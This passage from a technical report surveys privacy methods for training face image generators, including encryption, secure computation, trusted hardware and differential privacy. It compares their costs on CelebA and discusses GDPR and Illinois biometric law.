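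881 s × 932 / 0.12 ≈ 6.84 million s ≈ 79.19 days

The 881 seconds seems to cover a whole image rather than one forward pass, because Chen and colleagues give 8.8 seconds for a single pass. If so, one encrypted pass would take about 19 hours. The comparison also mixes two kinds of hardware, because the 35 seconds was measured on a graphics card. Chen and colleagues estimate that an encrypted image would take 5.72 days on a graphics card, still about 14,000 times as long as the 35-second unencrypted run.

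Even these estimates don't account for a basic limit of homomorphic encryption, which supports only addition and multiplication. A diffusion network also uses functions such as exponentials and square roots. Polynomials can approximate these, but the errors build up from layer to layer, and generating an image requires running the network many times.

Chen and colleagues reduced the time to 106 seconds by encrypting much less. The server runs most of the network on unencrypted data, and encryption covers only part of the image during the denoising arithmetic. To hide the image from the server, the user runs the first few layers on their own device. This protection looks weak for a public model, because the server's operator knows those layers and could search for an image that produces the same output.

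The most recent measured figure is for a genomic model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that processing one encrypted example took 1.86 hours on a data-centre graphics card, with the client doing some of the work. This suggests that encrypted use of large models is becoming feasible for occasional queries, but it provides little evidence about image generators.

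Training on encrypted data is much further from being practical, because it requires calculating gradients as well as predictions, many thousands of times. With a slowdown of 14,000, the 37-hour CelebA run of de Goede and colleagues would take about 60 years. The survey *SoK* (2025) reports that training on fully encrypted data still works only for simple models, such as logistic regression and shallow networks.

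### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation spreads a calculation over several computers so that none of them sees the data. Secure aggregation is a special case designed for sums. A more general method splits each number into random shares. If numbers wrap around at 100, a client could split 5 into 31, 58 and 16, which add up to 105. Each of three servers receives a different pair of shares, which look random without the third. Two servers that collude have all three shares and can recover the original numbers.

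The servers can add numbers without communicating, because each one just adds its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Functions such as exponentials require many multiplications. Diffusion models need vast numbers of multiplications and of these functions.

*CipherDM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this method to generate images with a diffusion model. With 50 denoising steps, a single handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels required about 11 GB of traffic between the servers and about 8 minutes of computation. With 1,000 steps, it required about 200 GB and about 2 hours.

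They also ran the noise-predicting network of Stable Diffusion. One step took 7,711 seconds, compared with 44 seconds unencrypted. Five steps took only 8,208 seconds, so most of the time for a single step seems to be fixed overhead. If each further step takes about 124 seconds, a 50-step image would take just under four hours, far less than the estimates for homomorphic encryption.

To save time, Zhao and colleagues replaced exponentials and similar functions with polynomials. They report no obvious loss of quality in their sample pictures, but replacing the network's SiLU functions raised the FID from 79 to 252, and some pictures contained a lot of noise. They protected only image generation, so the experiment does not show that anyone could train a face generator this way.

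In federated learning, clients can avoid most of this overhead by training locally and using the servers only to add up shares of their updates. The clients then have to trust the servers' operators not to collude.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory. Clients encrypt their data before sending it, and the processor keeps the protected memory encrypted, so the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read the data. Inside the processor, the program works with unencrypted data, which is much faster than computing on encrypted data.

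Before sending anything, the client must check which program will receive its data. The server's processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The client then compares this fingerprint with that of the published program. This procedure, called attestation, proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the code to determine whether it protects privacy.

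Google now trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in this way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the process:

1. The phone obtains an encryption key from a service that itself runs in trusted hardware.
2. It checks that a public log lists both this service and the programs that may use the data.
3. It encrypts its data, attaches the list of permitted programs and uploads everything.
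4. The service gives the decryption key only to those programs, and the operator sees only the results that they release.

The phones used to calculate gradients and send those, but they now upload the encrypted training data itself. The phones therefore no longer limit the size of the model, which would be a great advantage for image generators. But people's face photographs would leave their phones, which they probably do not expect of federated learning. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because Google has defined the term since 2024 by the client's control over its data rather than by where the training happens.

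Other systems keep more of the work with the clients. In Meta's Papaya, phones calculate the gradients and trusted hardware adds them up. *Private Computation Space* (2026) uses trusted hardware for federated learning in agriculture, because its designers considered multi-party computation too demanding. Google also uses trusted hardware to study how people use generative AI on their phones (Lagzdin and Ramage, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, 2025). None of these publications describes training a face generator.

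Clients must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Eichner and colleagues' design is not meant to protect against physical attacks or side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two physical attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a device plugged in between the memory and its slot. The paper notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. However, guards do not stop the data centre's own operator.

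If the trusted hardware fails, a design like Gboard's exposes the training data, while one like Papaya's exposes only updates. Combining trusted hardware with secure aggregation reduces the risk further. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps individual values encrypted even inside the trusted hardware. Each phone sends a single message, whereas earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds. The system collects statistics but does not train models.

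The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that protected graphics cards add less than 7% to the running time of a language model with 8 billion weights, but this figure does not cover training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most available trusted hardware protects only the main processor, which is often too slow to train large models.

### Detecting faulty and malicious clients

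Suppose clinic C sends 60 instead of 5, perhaps because of a software error. After the masks cancel, the server gets 71 instead of 16. The operator cannot tell which clinic caused this, or even that 71 is wrong. A malicious client could use the same weakness to damage the shared model or make it produce certain images in response to a secret prompt.

Without secure aggregation, the server can compare the clients' updates and exclude unusual ones. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can inspect the clients' data, so the updates are often the only evidence of a problem. Several methods for image generators also require access to individual updates. Phoenix disconnects clients whose models generate poor images, and the gradient fusion of Gu and colleagues needs each person's adapter separately. Neither method works if the server receives only the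 sum of the updates.

The most direct remedy is for each client to prove that its hidden update obeys certain rules. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a number lies between 0 and 10 without revealing it, which would stop C from sending 60 but not 9. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists such proofs among the available defences. Proofs for millions of weights take additional computing.

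The server could also add up the updates in small groups and compare the group sums. This narrows down the source of a problem, but smaller groups hide each client less well. Testing the shared model after every round reveals damage without exposing any client, but does not show which client caused it.

A program running on trusted hardware can check each update and release only the average, without showing individual updates to the operator. Clients can use trusted hardware too. In Intel's OpenFL, the server checks which code a client ran before accepting its update. *ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) produces a signed record of each step in a client's training. This method does not rely on the hardware to keep secrets, so attacks that leak data cannot undermine it. But even a correct record cannot show that the photographs were genuine or correctly labelled.

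The table summarises the methods. The costs come from different experiments and are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | individual updates, but not their sum | the server's operator and other clients | 1.2 times the upload for five clients, almost 2 times for thousands; bad updates are hard to detect |
| Homomorphic encryption of updates | individual updates | an operator without the key | larger messages and shared management of the key |
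| Homomorphic encryption of the whole model's work | images and intermediate results | the server's operator | an estimated 6 to 79 days per image; training is impractical |
| Multi-party computation with three servers | images, prompts and model weights | each server, if no two collude | about 11 to 230 GB of traffic for one tiny image |
| Trusted hardware | uploaded data and everything except the released results | the server's operator, if the hardware is secure | under 7% more time to run a large language model on protected graphics cards; trust in the manufacturer |
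| Trusted hardware with secure aggregation | individual contributions, even if the hardware fails | the server's operator | works for sums, not for training on uploaded photographs |

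## Differential privacy and its cost in image quality

Secure aggregation hides each client's update but does not limit what can be learned from the finished model. Differential privacy limits this by adding enough noise during training that no single contribution has much effect on the result. Researchers have used it to generate small images of celebrity faces with a moderate loss of quality, but they had all the photographs in one place and started with a model trained on public images. Their guarantees also cover one photograph at a time, which is weak protection for someone who appears in many. Hiding everything a client holds takes much more noise, and with only a few clients, the noise overwhelms what the model could learn.

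### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, were the first to train a diffusion model with it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The computer picks a random batch of photographs and calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
2. It clips the gradients, which means scaling down any gradient longer than a limit C.
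3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size B.
4. It updates the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

The gradient that changes the weights is therefore

noisy gradient = (1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σ · C · z)

Here z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the noise multiplier σ sets the strength of the noise. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same. No photograph can change the sum by more than C, so noise of about that size makes it hard to tell whether the photograph was included.

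If every step used all the photographs, the total after T steps would be at most

ε = T/(2σ²) + √(2T · ln(1/δ)) / σ

With σ = 1 and a δ of one in a million, a single step has an ε of 5.8 and 100 steps have an ε of 103. Keeping the total at 5.8 for 100 steps would take a σ of 10. Choosing batches at random makes the total ε much lower, because an observer does not know which steps used a given photograph. Dockhorn and colleagues used batches of about 2,048 on CelebA, so each training photograph took part in only about 1.3% of the steps. Training has to stop when the total reaches the chosen ε. Generating any number of images from the finished model does not increase ε.

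Diffusion training is hard to fit into such a budget because it normally takes a very large number of steps, each with a randomly chosen noise level. Dockhorn and colleagues therefore used each photograph at several noise levels in the same step and averaged the results before clipping. The photograph still contributes at most C, so this takes more computation but uses no more of the privacy budget. On handwritten digits at ε = 1, using 32 noise levels instead of one reduced the FID from 76.9 to 34.8.

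### Who adds the noise

In federated learning, the system can clip each client's whole update instead of the gradient for each photograph. The noise can then be added by the server, by each client separately, or by the clients jointly under secure aggregation. The table shows how the noise affects each number in the averaged update in these three cases, for 100 clients and σ · C = 1.

| Who adds the noise | Noise each client adds | Noise in the average | What the server's operator sees |
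|---|---|---|---|
| Server | none | 0.01 | every client's exact update |
| Each client, enough to protect itself | 1 | 0.1 | noisy updates |
| All clients together, under secure aggregation | 0.1 | 0.01 | only the noisy sum |

If the server adds the noise, the guarantee holds against users of the model but not against the operator. If each client adds enough noise to protect its update, nobody has to trust the server, but the average contains ten times as much noise. Patel and colleagues' theorem for noised photographs is a guarantee of this kind. Under secure aggregation, each client can add much less noise, because the masks hide its update and the noise from all the clients adds up to the required amount.

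In the third arrangement, a client that drops out doesn't contribute its noise, and clients that collude with the operator can reveal theirs, so the others have to add a little extra. The noise also has to consist of whole numbers, because the masks work only on those.

### One image, one person or one client

The CelebA studies described below all protect individual photographs. Their ε limits how much the model can change if someone adds or removes one photograph, or in some cases replaces one. However, CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person.

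If one photograph has an ε of 1 and δ is zero, the guarantee for 20 photographs is an ε of 20. The factor e^ε then rises from 2.7 to 485 million, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. With a δ of one in a million, the usual formula for groups gives a δ above 1 for the 20 photographs, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be much smaller. But 20 similar portraits push the model in similar directions, and a guarantee for single images protects poorly in that situation. An adapter trained on one person is the extreme case because every photograph shows the same face. Hiding one photograph's contribution does not hide the face, which may be why noise did not reliably stop Yao's attack.

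Protecting a person, rather than a single photograph, requires clipping the combined gradient of all that person's photographs to C. This is simple if the photographs are labelled by person, but each person's contribution is then hidden among fewer others. A batch of 2,048 people would include a fifth of the people in CelebA, while a batch of 2,048 photographs includes only 1% of the photographs, so choosing batches at random would reduce the privacy loss much less.

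Protecting each person is harder in federated learning because one person may appear in several clients' data. A patient may attend two clinics, and a wedding guest may appear in photographs on 50 phones. A guarantee for each client covers everything on one phone, so the limit for a guest who appears on all 50 is 50 times the stated ε. The clients could enforce a common limit for each person only by comparing faces across phones, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

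Face recognition cannot replace a calculation of this kind. In *Picture the Epsilon*, Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of calculating an "epsilon" from the face-recognition vectors of generated images. They used artificial vectors with a known ε. In one case, every identity gave exactly the same distribution of results, so the true ε was zero, but two of the methods gave large values and a third, based on a classifier, often gave infinity.

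The infinite values come from small samples. Suppose a classifier is used to identify which of two people an image came from. If it correctly identifies the first person 50% of the time and mistakes the second for the first 1% of the time, ε must be at least ln(0.50/0.01), or 3.9, when δ is zero. If a small test contains none of these mistakes, the calculation divides by zero. The classifier method avoids this if the auditor chooses the classifier on one set of images, tests it on another and allows for sampling error. It can then prove that a claimed ε is too low. But as Zareian Jahromi and colleagues stress, failing to find a violation does not prove that a generator is private.

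### How large the noise is compared with the update

Suppose that each client sends an update clipped to length C, and that σ is 1. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of C for each number. If the update has d numbers, the noise vector has a length of about √d · C. For the network that de Goede and colleagues trained on CelebA, this is

√14,892,477 ≈ 3,859

times the clipping limit. Averaging over five clients divides it by five, to 772 times the limit. Averaging over 10,000 clients reduces it to 0.39 times. The average of the real updates cannot be longer than C, so with five clients the noise is at least 772 times as long as the information it is mixed with.

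A whole training run needs still more noise. By the formula above, 30 rounds with the same five clients require a σ of 3.1 to reach an ε of 10 (with a δ of 0.00001), which still gives little protection. At that σ, the noise is about 2,400 times the limit.

The damage is somewhat less than the length of the noise vector suggests, because the noise is spread over almost 15 million directions. With five clients and σ = 1, the noise in any one direction is only about a fifth of the clipping limit. Noise from different rounds also partly cancels out, while useful changes add up. But the network works only if a very large number of weights are right at once, and a few dozen rounds are far too few to average out this much noise.

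Shorter updates reduce the noise, as the following figures for σ = 1 show. The adapter in the third row comes from *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| What the client sends | Numbers in the update | Noise ÷ limit, 5 clients | Noise ÷ limit, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text-to-image model | 1 billion | 6,325 | 3.2 |
| Network of de Goede and colleagues | 14,892,477 | 772 | 0.39 |
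| Adapter of Tsai and colleagues | 479,000 | 138 | 0.07 |
| Lightweight DreamBooth | 30,000 | 35 | 0.02 |
| Word vector | 512 | 4.5 | 0.002 |

The noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so four times as many weights means twice as much noise. (Dockhorn and colleagues write that it grows in direct proportion, which is incorrect for noise of this kind.) Doubling the number of clients halves the noise. A small adapter therefore greatly helps a company with thousands of phones, but five hospitals that each want to hide their whole contribution would have too much noise even if they trained only a single word vector.

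Training an adapter instead of the whole network gives better images for the same ε, but it does not lower ε. *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods have the same privacy guarantee if the clipping limit, noise multiplier, batches and number of steps are the same. Public pretraining also improves images at the same ε, because a model that can already generate faces needs fewer steps on the private photographs, and fewer steps require less noise.

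### Private face generation on CelebA

Several groups have measured the cost in image quality on CelebA. All of them trained centrally, with one organisation holding the photographs and adding the noise. Each step could therefore combine thousands of photographs, and none of the usual problems of federated training arose. The main methods are:

- DPDM, by Dockhorn and colleagues, trains a small diffusion model of 1.8 million weights from scratch.
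- DP-MEPF converts the private photographs into features with a network pretrained on public images, averages the features and adds noise to the average. A generator then learns to match it.
- PrivImage makes a noisy count of what the private images contain, pretrains on public images with similar content and continues with DP-SGD.
- DP-LDM, by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *DP-LDMs*, starts from a latent diffusion model pretrained on public images and trains only its attention layers, about a tenth of the weights.
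- Private adapter tuning, by Tsai and colleagues, adds LoRA adapters to the attention layers of such a model.

The table shows the FID for each image size. The PrivImage figures are those Tsai and colleagues report for its better version, a GAN.

| Image size | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | DPDM | 71.8 | – | 21.1 |
| | DP-MEPF | 17.2 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| | DP-LDM | 25.8 | 16.8 | 16.2 |
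| 64 × 64 | DPDM | – | – | 78.3 |
| | PrivImage | 45.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| | DP-MEPF | 20.4 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| | DP-LDM | 21.1 | 16.1 | 14.3 |
| | Private adapter tuning | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| 256 × 256 (CelebA-HQ) | DP-LDM | 25.6 | 20.5 | 19.0 |
| | Private adapter tuning | 20.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 |

DPDM, the only method here without public pretraining, loses the most image quality. At ε = 10, its FID rises from 21.1 for 32 × 32 images to 78.3 for 64 × 64 images. At 32 × 32, its FID more than triples when ε falls from 10 to 1. The pretrained methods are much less sensitive to ε. With an adapter, lowering ε from 10 to 1 at 64 × 64 raises the FID by only 3.6. Long and colleagues scored 5.86 at this size with central training and no privacy noise, so an FID of 8.4 looks close to normal quality, although the two studies used different models and pretraining.

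Some of this quality comes from using more computing power. Liu and colleagues lowered the FID at ε = 10 from 17.2 to 14.3 by increasing the batch from 512 photographs to 8,192. Tsai and colleagues lowered theirs from 12.3 to 8.4 by using each photograph at four noise levels per step, which lengthened each pass over the data from 22 minutes to 70. A phone or a small clinic might not have enough photographs or computing power for either method.

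The two groups disagree about whether smaller adapters are better. Liu and colleagues got worse faces from adapters than from training the attention layers in full. Full training, with 8 million parameters, gave an FID of 14.3, while adapters with 1.3 million and 20,000 parameters gave 16.0 and 22.6. They suggest that very large batches reduce the noise enough to make a larger update worthwhile. Tsai and colleagues got their best result with 479,000 parameters, and slightly worse results when they halved or doubled the adapter's size. They also adapted the layer that processes the output of each attention block, and leaving it out raised the FID from 8.4 to 11.2. The choice of layers may therefore matter as much as the number of parameters.

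A single word vector would have the least noise, but it can't hold enough information to represent a varied collection of images. When Tsai and colleagues applied private textual inversion to 30,000 celebrity portraits, the FID was 72.6 at ε = 1 and 48.9 at ε = 10. It was still 41.1 without noise, so most of the loss in image quality came from the method itself.

Methods with very good scores should be treated with care because their privacy proofs may be wrong. DP-Promise has the lowest FID at 32 × 32 in Liu and colleagues' comparison (6.0 at ε = 10). It adds less noise by counting the noise that diffusion training already adds to the images toward its privacy guarantee. But Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *DPImageBench* that it does not strictly satisfy differential privacy, and they left it out of their tests. Dockhorn and colleagues likewise excluded two earlier methods and proved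 that one of them leaks private information.

### Independent tests and newer methods

Comparisons between studies are unreliable even for the same method. At 256 × 256 and ε = 10, Liu and colleagues measured an FID of 41.8 for DP-MEPF, while Tsai and colleagues reported 200.8. *DPImageBench* therefore tested twelve methods with the same code, similar network sizes and the same public images. The table shows the FID of several of these methods on CelebA at ε = 10.

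| Method | Public pretraining | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | no | 28.8 | 106.7 | 210.8 |
| DP-FETA | no | 24.8 | 89.4 | 173.6 |
| DP-LDM | yes | 40.4 | 110.7 | 156.1 |
| Private adapter tuning | yes | 32.2 | 99.2 | 169.9 |
| PrivImage | yes | 11.3 | 23.6 | 106.3 |
| Private Evolution | yes | 22.0 | 26.8 | 59.4 |

Most methods performed much worse as the images grew. At 64 × 64, private adapter tuning scored 99.2, compared with the 8.4 that Tsai and colleagues reported, while PrivImage did better than in their comparison. The benchmark used a different δ and a small network of 3.8 million weights for all the diffusion methods. The benchmark paper says that a larger network might do better. The low published scores may therefore be correct, but they seem to depend on a good pretrained model and careful tuning. Tuning can reveal something about the private photographs,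 and most studies do not include it in ε.

Private Evolution held up best at 128 × 128 because it does not train on the private photographs. A public model generates many images, each private photograph counts as one vote for the generated image most like it, and the system adds noise to the vote counts. The public model then produces variations of the images with the most votes. One photograph changes the counts very little, so they need much less noise than a model's millions of weights would. The method might suit federated learning, since clients could send their votes through secure aggregation. But it can only produce faces that the public model can already generate, which would be a problem for faces with a rare syndrome.

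Results from *DP-SAPF*, a newer method from the same group, may explain some of the collapses. The group reran private adapter tuning and DP-LDM with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 256 × 256 CelebA faces. Both failed completely, with FIDs above 240, largely because of which layers were trained. When the group trained only one type of matrix in the layers that take in the prompt, the FIDs at ε = 10 fell to 34.0 and 40.6. In layers with small gradients, the noise overwhelms the signal and damages what the model had already learned.

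DP-SAPF measures the gradient of each matrix on the private photographs, adds noise to these measurements, and trains adapters only for the matrices with the largest values. The selection uses 0.17% of the privacy budget at ε = 10. Its FID was 25.0 at ε = 1 and 23.6 at ε = 10, the best of the six methods compared. A classifier trained on faces generated at ε = 10 correctly identified the sex of real people 90% of the time.

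Researchers rarely check whether the privacy guarantees hold in practice. *DPImageBench* lists 13 methods, only two of which the original studies tested for leakage. One test compared generated images with the nearest private ones, and the other used membership inference. Neither would show whether someone with 20 photographs in the training set was recognisable.

### Federated training with privacy noise

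Augenstein, McMahan and colleagues (2019) combined federated learning with differential privacy for image generation before diffusion models were common. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, they trained a federated GAN with a privacy guarantee for each user. The clients trained the discriminator, which needs real images, and the server added noise to the average of their clipped updates. The server trained the generator using only the noisy discriminator, so the guarantee covered the generator too. The researchers wanted to help engineers find faults in data that nobody was allowed to see. In one test, a simulated bug swapped light and dark in some users' images, and the swap was visible in the generated images. The images were handwritten characters, which are much simpler than faces.

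None of the studies described here trained a face diffusion model by federated averaging with a differential privacy guarantee. The closest later result on faces is from Patel and colleagues, whose clients sent heavily noised CelebA photographs instead of model updates, with an ε of 10 for each image. Results from centralized training overstate how well federated averaging with such a guarantee would work on phones. Dockhorn and colleagues combined 2,048 photographs in each step. A guarantee for each phone would need thousands of phones in every round to keep the noise similarly low, and the people photographed would differ from phone to phone.

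Hiding each patient is a better option for clinics than hiding the whole clinic. Each clinic can run DP-SGD on its own photographs and clip each patient's contribution. Its updates are then private before they leave the clinic, so clinics don't need to place special trust in the server. With 2,048 patients in a batch, σ = 1 and the network of de Goede and colleagues, the noise in one step at one clinic would be 1.9 times the clipping limit. Averaging the steps of five clinics would reduce it to 0.84 times, compared with 772 times for hiding a whole clinic. A patient who attends two of the clinics would have up to twice the stated ε. However, few clinics have thousands of patients with suitable portraits, and smaller batches increase the noise.

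### Unequal quality for different groups

Privacy noise does more harm to groups with few photographs. Suppose a batch of 2,048 includes two photographs of people with a rare syndrome, and the noise multiplier σ is 1. If C is the clipping limit, the gradients from those two photographs can push the model at most 2C in the direction that represents the syndrome, while the noise in that direction is typically about C. The other 2,046 photographs can push the model up to 2,046C towards what typical faces have in common. Clipping adds to the harm because a model predicts unusual faces badly at first, so their gradients tend to be longer and are cut more.

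Better training methods can reduce this gap but cannot remove it. If three patients with a syndrome contribute one photograph each and ε is 0.1, their combined ε is 0.3. Ignoring δ, a generator trained with their photographs is at most 1.35 times as likely to produce any given result as one trained without them. It therefore cannot reliably learn a syndrome that only those three photographs show. Strong privacy thus conflicts with the purpose of the generator for a network of clinics studying rare disorders.

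The best-known evidence that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups comes from classifiers. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that a gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and that the gap was wider than without privacy noise. A generator trained with DP-SGD might generate under-represented faces less well for the same reason, or generate fewer of them.

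The usual scores on CelebA, one FID for all the images and one accuracy for recognising sex, would not reveal such a gap, even between women and men. About 61% of the CelebA test photographs show women, so a classifier that always answered "woman" would be right 61% of the time and wrong about every man. Several methods in *DPImageBench* have accuracies of 61% to 62% at the larger image sizes, which suggests that classifiers trained on their generated faces learned almost nothing about telling men and women apart. Separate scores for each group would show this, though computing them on private photographs also uses some of the privacy budget.

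### Whether pretraining on scraped faces defeats the purpose

The best private results depend on public pretraining, and the privacy guarantee measured by ε does not cover the people in the public images. Liu and colleagues generated faces from text prompts with an FID of 15.6 at ε = 10, starting from a model trained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million images from the web. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) describes a method that uses the private CelebA photographs for only part of the denoising and a public model, trained on Flickr faces from the FFHQ dataset, for the rest.

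Whether pretraining on public images defeats the purpose of differential privacy depends on whose photographs those images include. If a patient's portraits have never been online, the guarantee for the private training stage still limits what the finished model can reveal about them. Someone whose photographs are in both collections has no such protection, because the model may already have learned their face before any noise was added. Gong and colleagues acknowledge in *DP-SAPF* that the two collections may overlap. They compared methods only on the same public model, so the ranking is fair, but the privacy problem remains.

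With CelebA, the overlap probably also makes the results look better than they would for people who are not famous. A fairer test would use portraits that could not have been in the public model's training data.

Developers can pretrain without scraped face collections. *DPImageBench* rules out LAION as a public dataset because of privacy and copyright concerns, and pretrains on ImageNet or photographs of places instead. The adapter of Tsai and colleagues also started from ImageNet, so it reached an FID of 8.4 without a dedicated face collection, though ImageNet also contains pictures of people. But in the benchmark, pretraining helped most when the public images resembled the private ones, which gives developers a reason to prefer faces. Portraits from volunteers, if there were enough of them, would resemble the private images without having to be scraped.

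Another approach is to use no public images. *From Easy to Hard* (2025) introduced DP-FETA, which first teaches the model rough shapes and colours from noisy averages of many private photographs, then continues training with DP-SGD. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an intermediate stage that teaches textures and edges, which improved the FID on CelebA by 20.2%. Such methods still need much improvement. In *DPImageBench*, DP-FETA had an FID of 89.4 on 64 × 64 faces at ε = 10, compared with 23.6 for PrivImage, which was first trained on public images.

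## Consent, legal duties and misuse when the images stay local

Data protection law still applies to photographs that never leave a phone or a clinic. Training is a use of the photographs, so whoever organises it needs a legal basis and has to inform the people in the pictures. Model updates and finished models can count as personal data too. Local training avoids creating a central collection of faces that someone could steal or use for another purpose. But it makes it harder to find out which photographs a generator learned from, and it doesn't stop the generator from producing deceptive or sexual images of real people.

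### When a face photograph counts as biometric data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recognisable photograph is personal data but not automatically biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. The article gives facial images as an example, but Recital 51 explains that photographs qualify only when processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Article 9 prohibits the use of biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

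Photographs used only to train a generator are probably ordinary personal data, because the generator learns to predict noise, not to identify people. The organiser still needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Some privacy measures, however, depend on face recognition, which turns each face into a vector that can identify the person. These measures include checking generated faces against the training photographs and grouping unlabelled photographs by person to limit each person's contribution. A developer who adds them may have to meet the stricter rules for biometric data.

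Clinics have to meet the strict rules anyway, because Article 9 also covers health data and a portrait that shows a syndrome reveals a diagnosis. Mixed collections can fall under the same rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, cites a 2023 court ruling on this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). If an organisation collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

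The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of "hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs and information captured from patients in a health care setting. A company that obtains face scans must explain in writing why it needs them and how long it will keep them, and get a written release. It must destroy them once they have served their purpose or three years after its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since an amendment in August 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation.

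Storing face scans on the user's device may take a company outside Illinois's biometric privacy law, but courts have ruled inconsistently. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court found that Apple did not possess or collect the face and fingerprint data that iPhones use for unlocking, because users controlled it on their own devices. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a federal court let a claim proceed over Apple's Photos app, which scans faces to group pictures by person, even though these scans were also on users' devices. One difference is that people choose to set up face unlocking, whereas the plaintiffs in *Hazlitt* said the app scanned faces automatically. It is uncertain whether the weights of an image generator could ever count as a scan of face geometry.

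### Benefits and risks in the EDPS paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) wrote a 2025 paper on federated learning, which the AEPD presented on 10 June in *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025). The paper describes the technology and does not set out an official policy position.

The EDPS paper identifies several benefits of federated learning over central training. Each organisation sends model parameters instead of its dataset, which supports the GDPR's data minimisation principle. The organisation also keeps control over who can use its data, so others are less able to use them for a new purpose. If the data are sensitive, local processing can help show that a project is proportionate in a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.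 A single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. However, the paper notes that federated learning does not reduce how much personal data each client uses locally.

In federated learning, the server's operator cannot compare the clients' datasets or easily check where they came from, so errors and bias are harder to find. Clients can also insert false data or tamper with their updates. Attackers can target any device, and phone owners usually lack the expertise to secure their part of the system. The paper recommends combining federated learning with other protections, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy.

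The UK data protection regulator takes a similar view in its guest post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It recommends a "motivated intruder" test at each stage to check whether a determined outsider could identify someone by reasonable means. For a face generator, the test should include photographs from social media, because an intruder could use them to match a reconstructed face to a name.

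### Whether an update is personal data

According to the EDPS paper, whether an update is personal data depends on whether someone can extract information about an individual from it. The responsible organisation must assess this case by case, and should do so before training starts. An adapter trained on one person's portraits would very likely be personal data, since the server's operator can use it to generate that person's face. An update based on 32,500 photographs is a less clear case, and secure aggregation makes identification harder still.

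Whether data count as personal can also depend on who holds them. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), issued on 4 September, concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body handling the case, passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to link them to the people who wrote them. The Court ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient cannot reasonably identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal data for that recipient.

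But the Court also ruled that the Board had to tell people about the recipient, Deloitte, when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify people. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation in this case, which applies to EU institutions, defines personal data and pseudonymisation as the GDPR does, so the ruling is relevant to companies too.

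A clinic that can identify its patients should tell them that it will send model updates to a server, even if the server's operator could not identify anyone from them. The operator may have fewer duties, but only if identifying people is impractical. Removing names is not enough if the face remains recognisable, so the lightly noised photographs that some methods send would probably still be personal data for the operator.

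### When a finished model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer who can show that a model is anonymous has far fewer duties. For a model to be anonymous, the EDPB requires an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data about the people in the training data from the model and of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

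The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is a poor defence. A generator would fail this test even if it reproduced only one patient out of 10,000.

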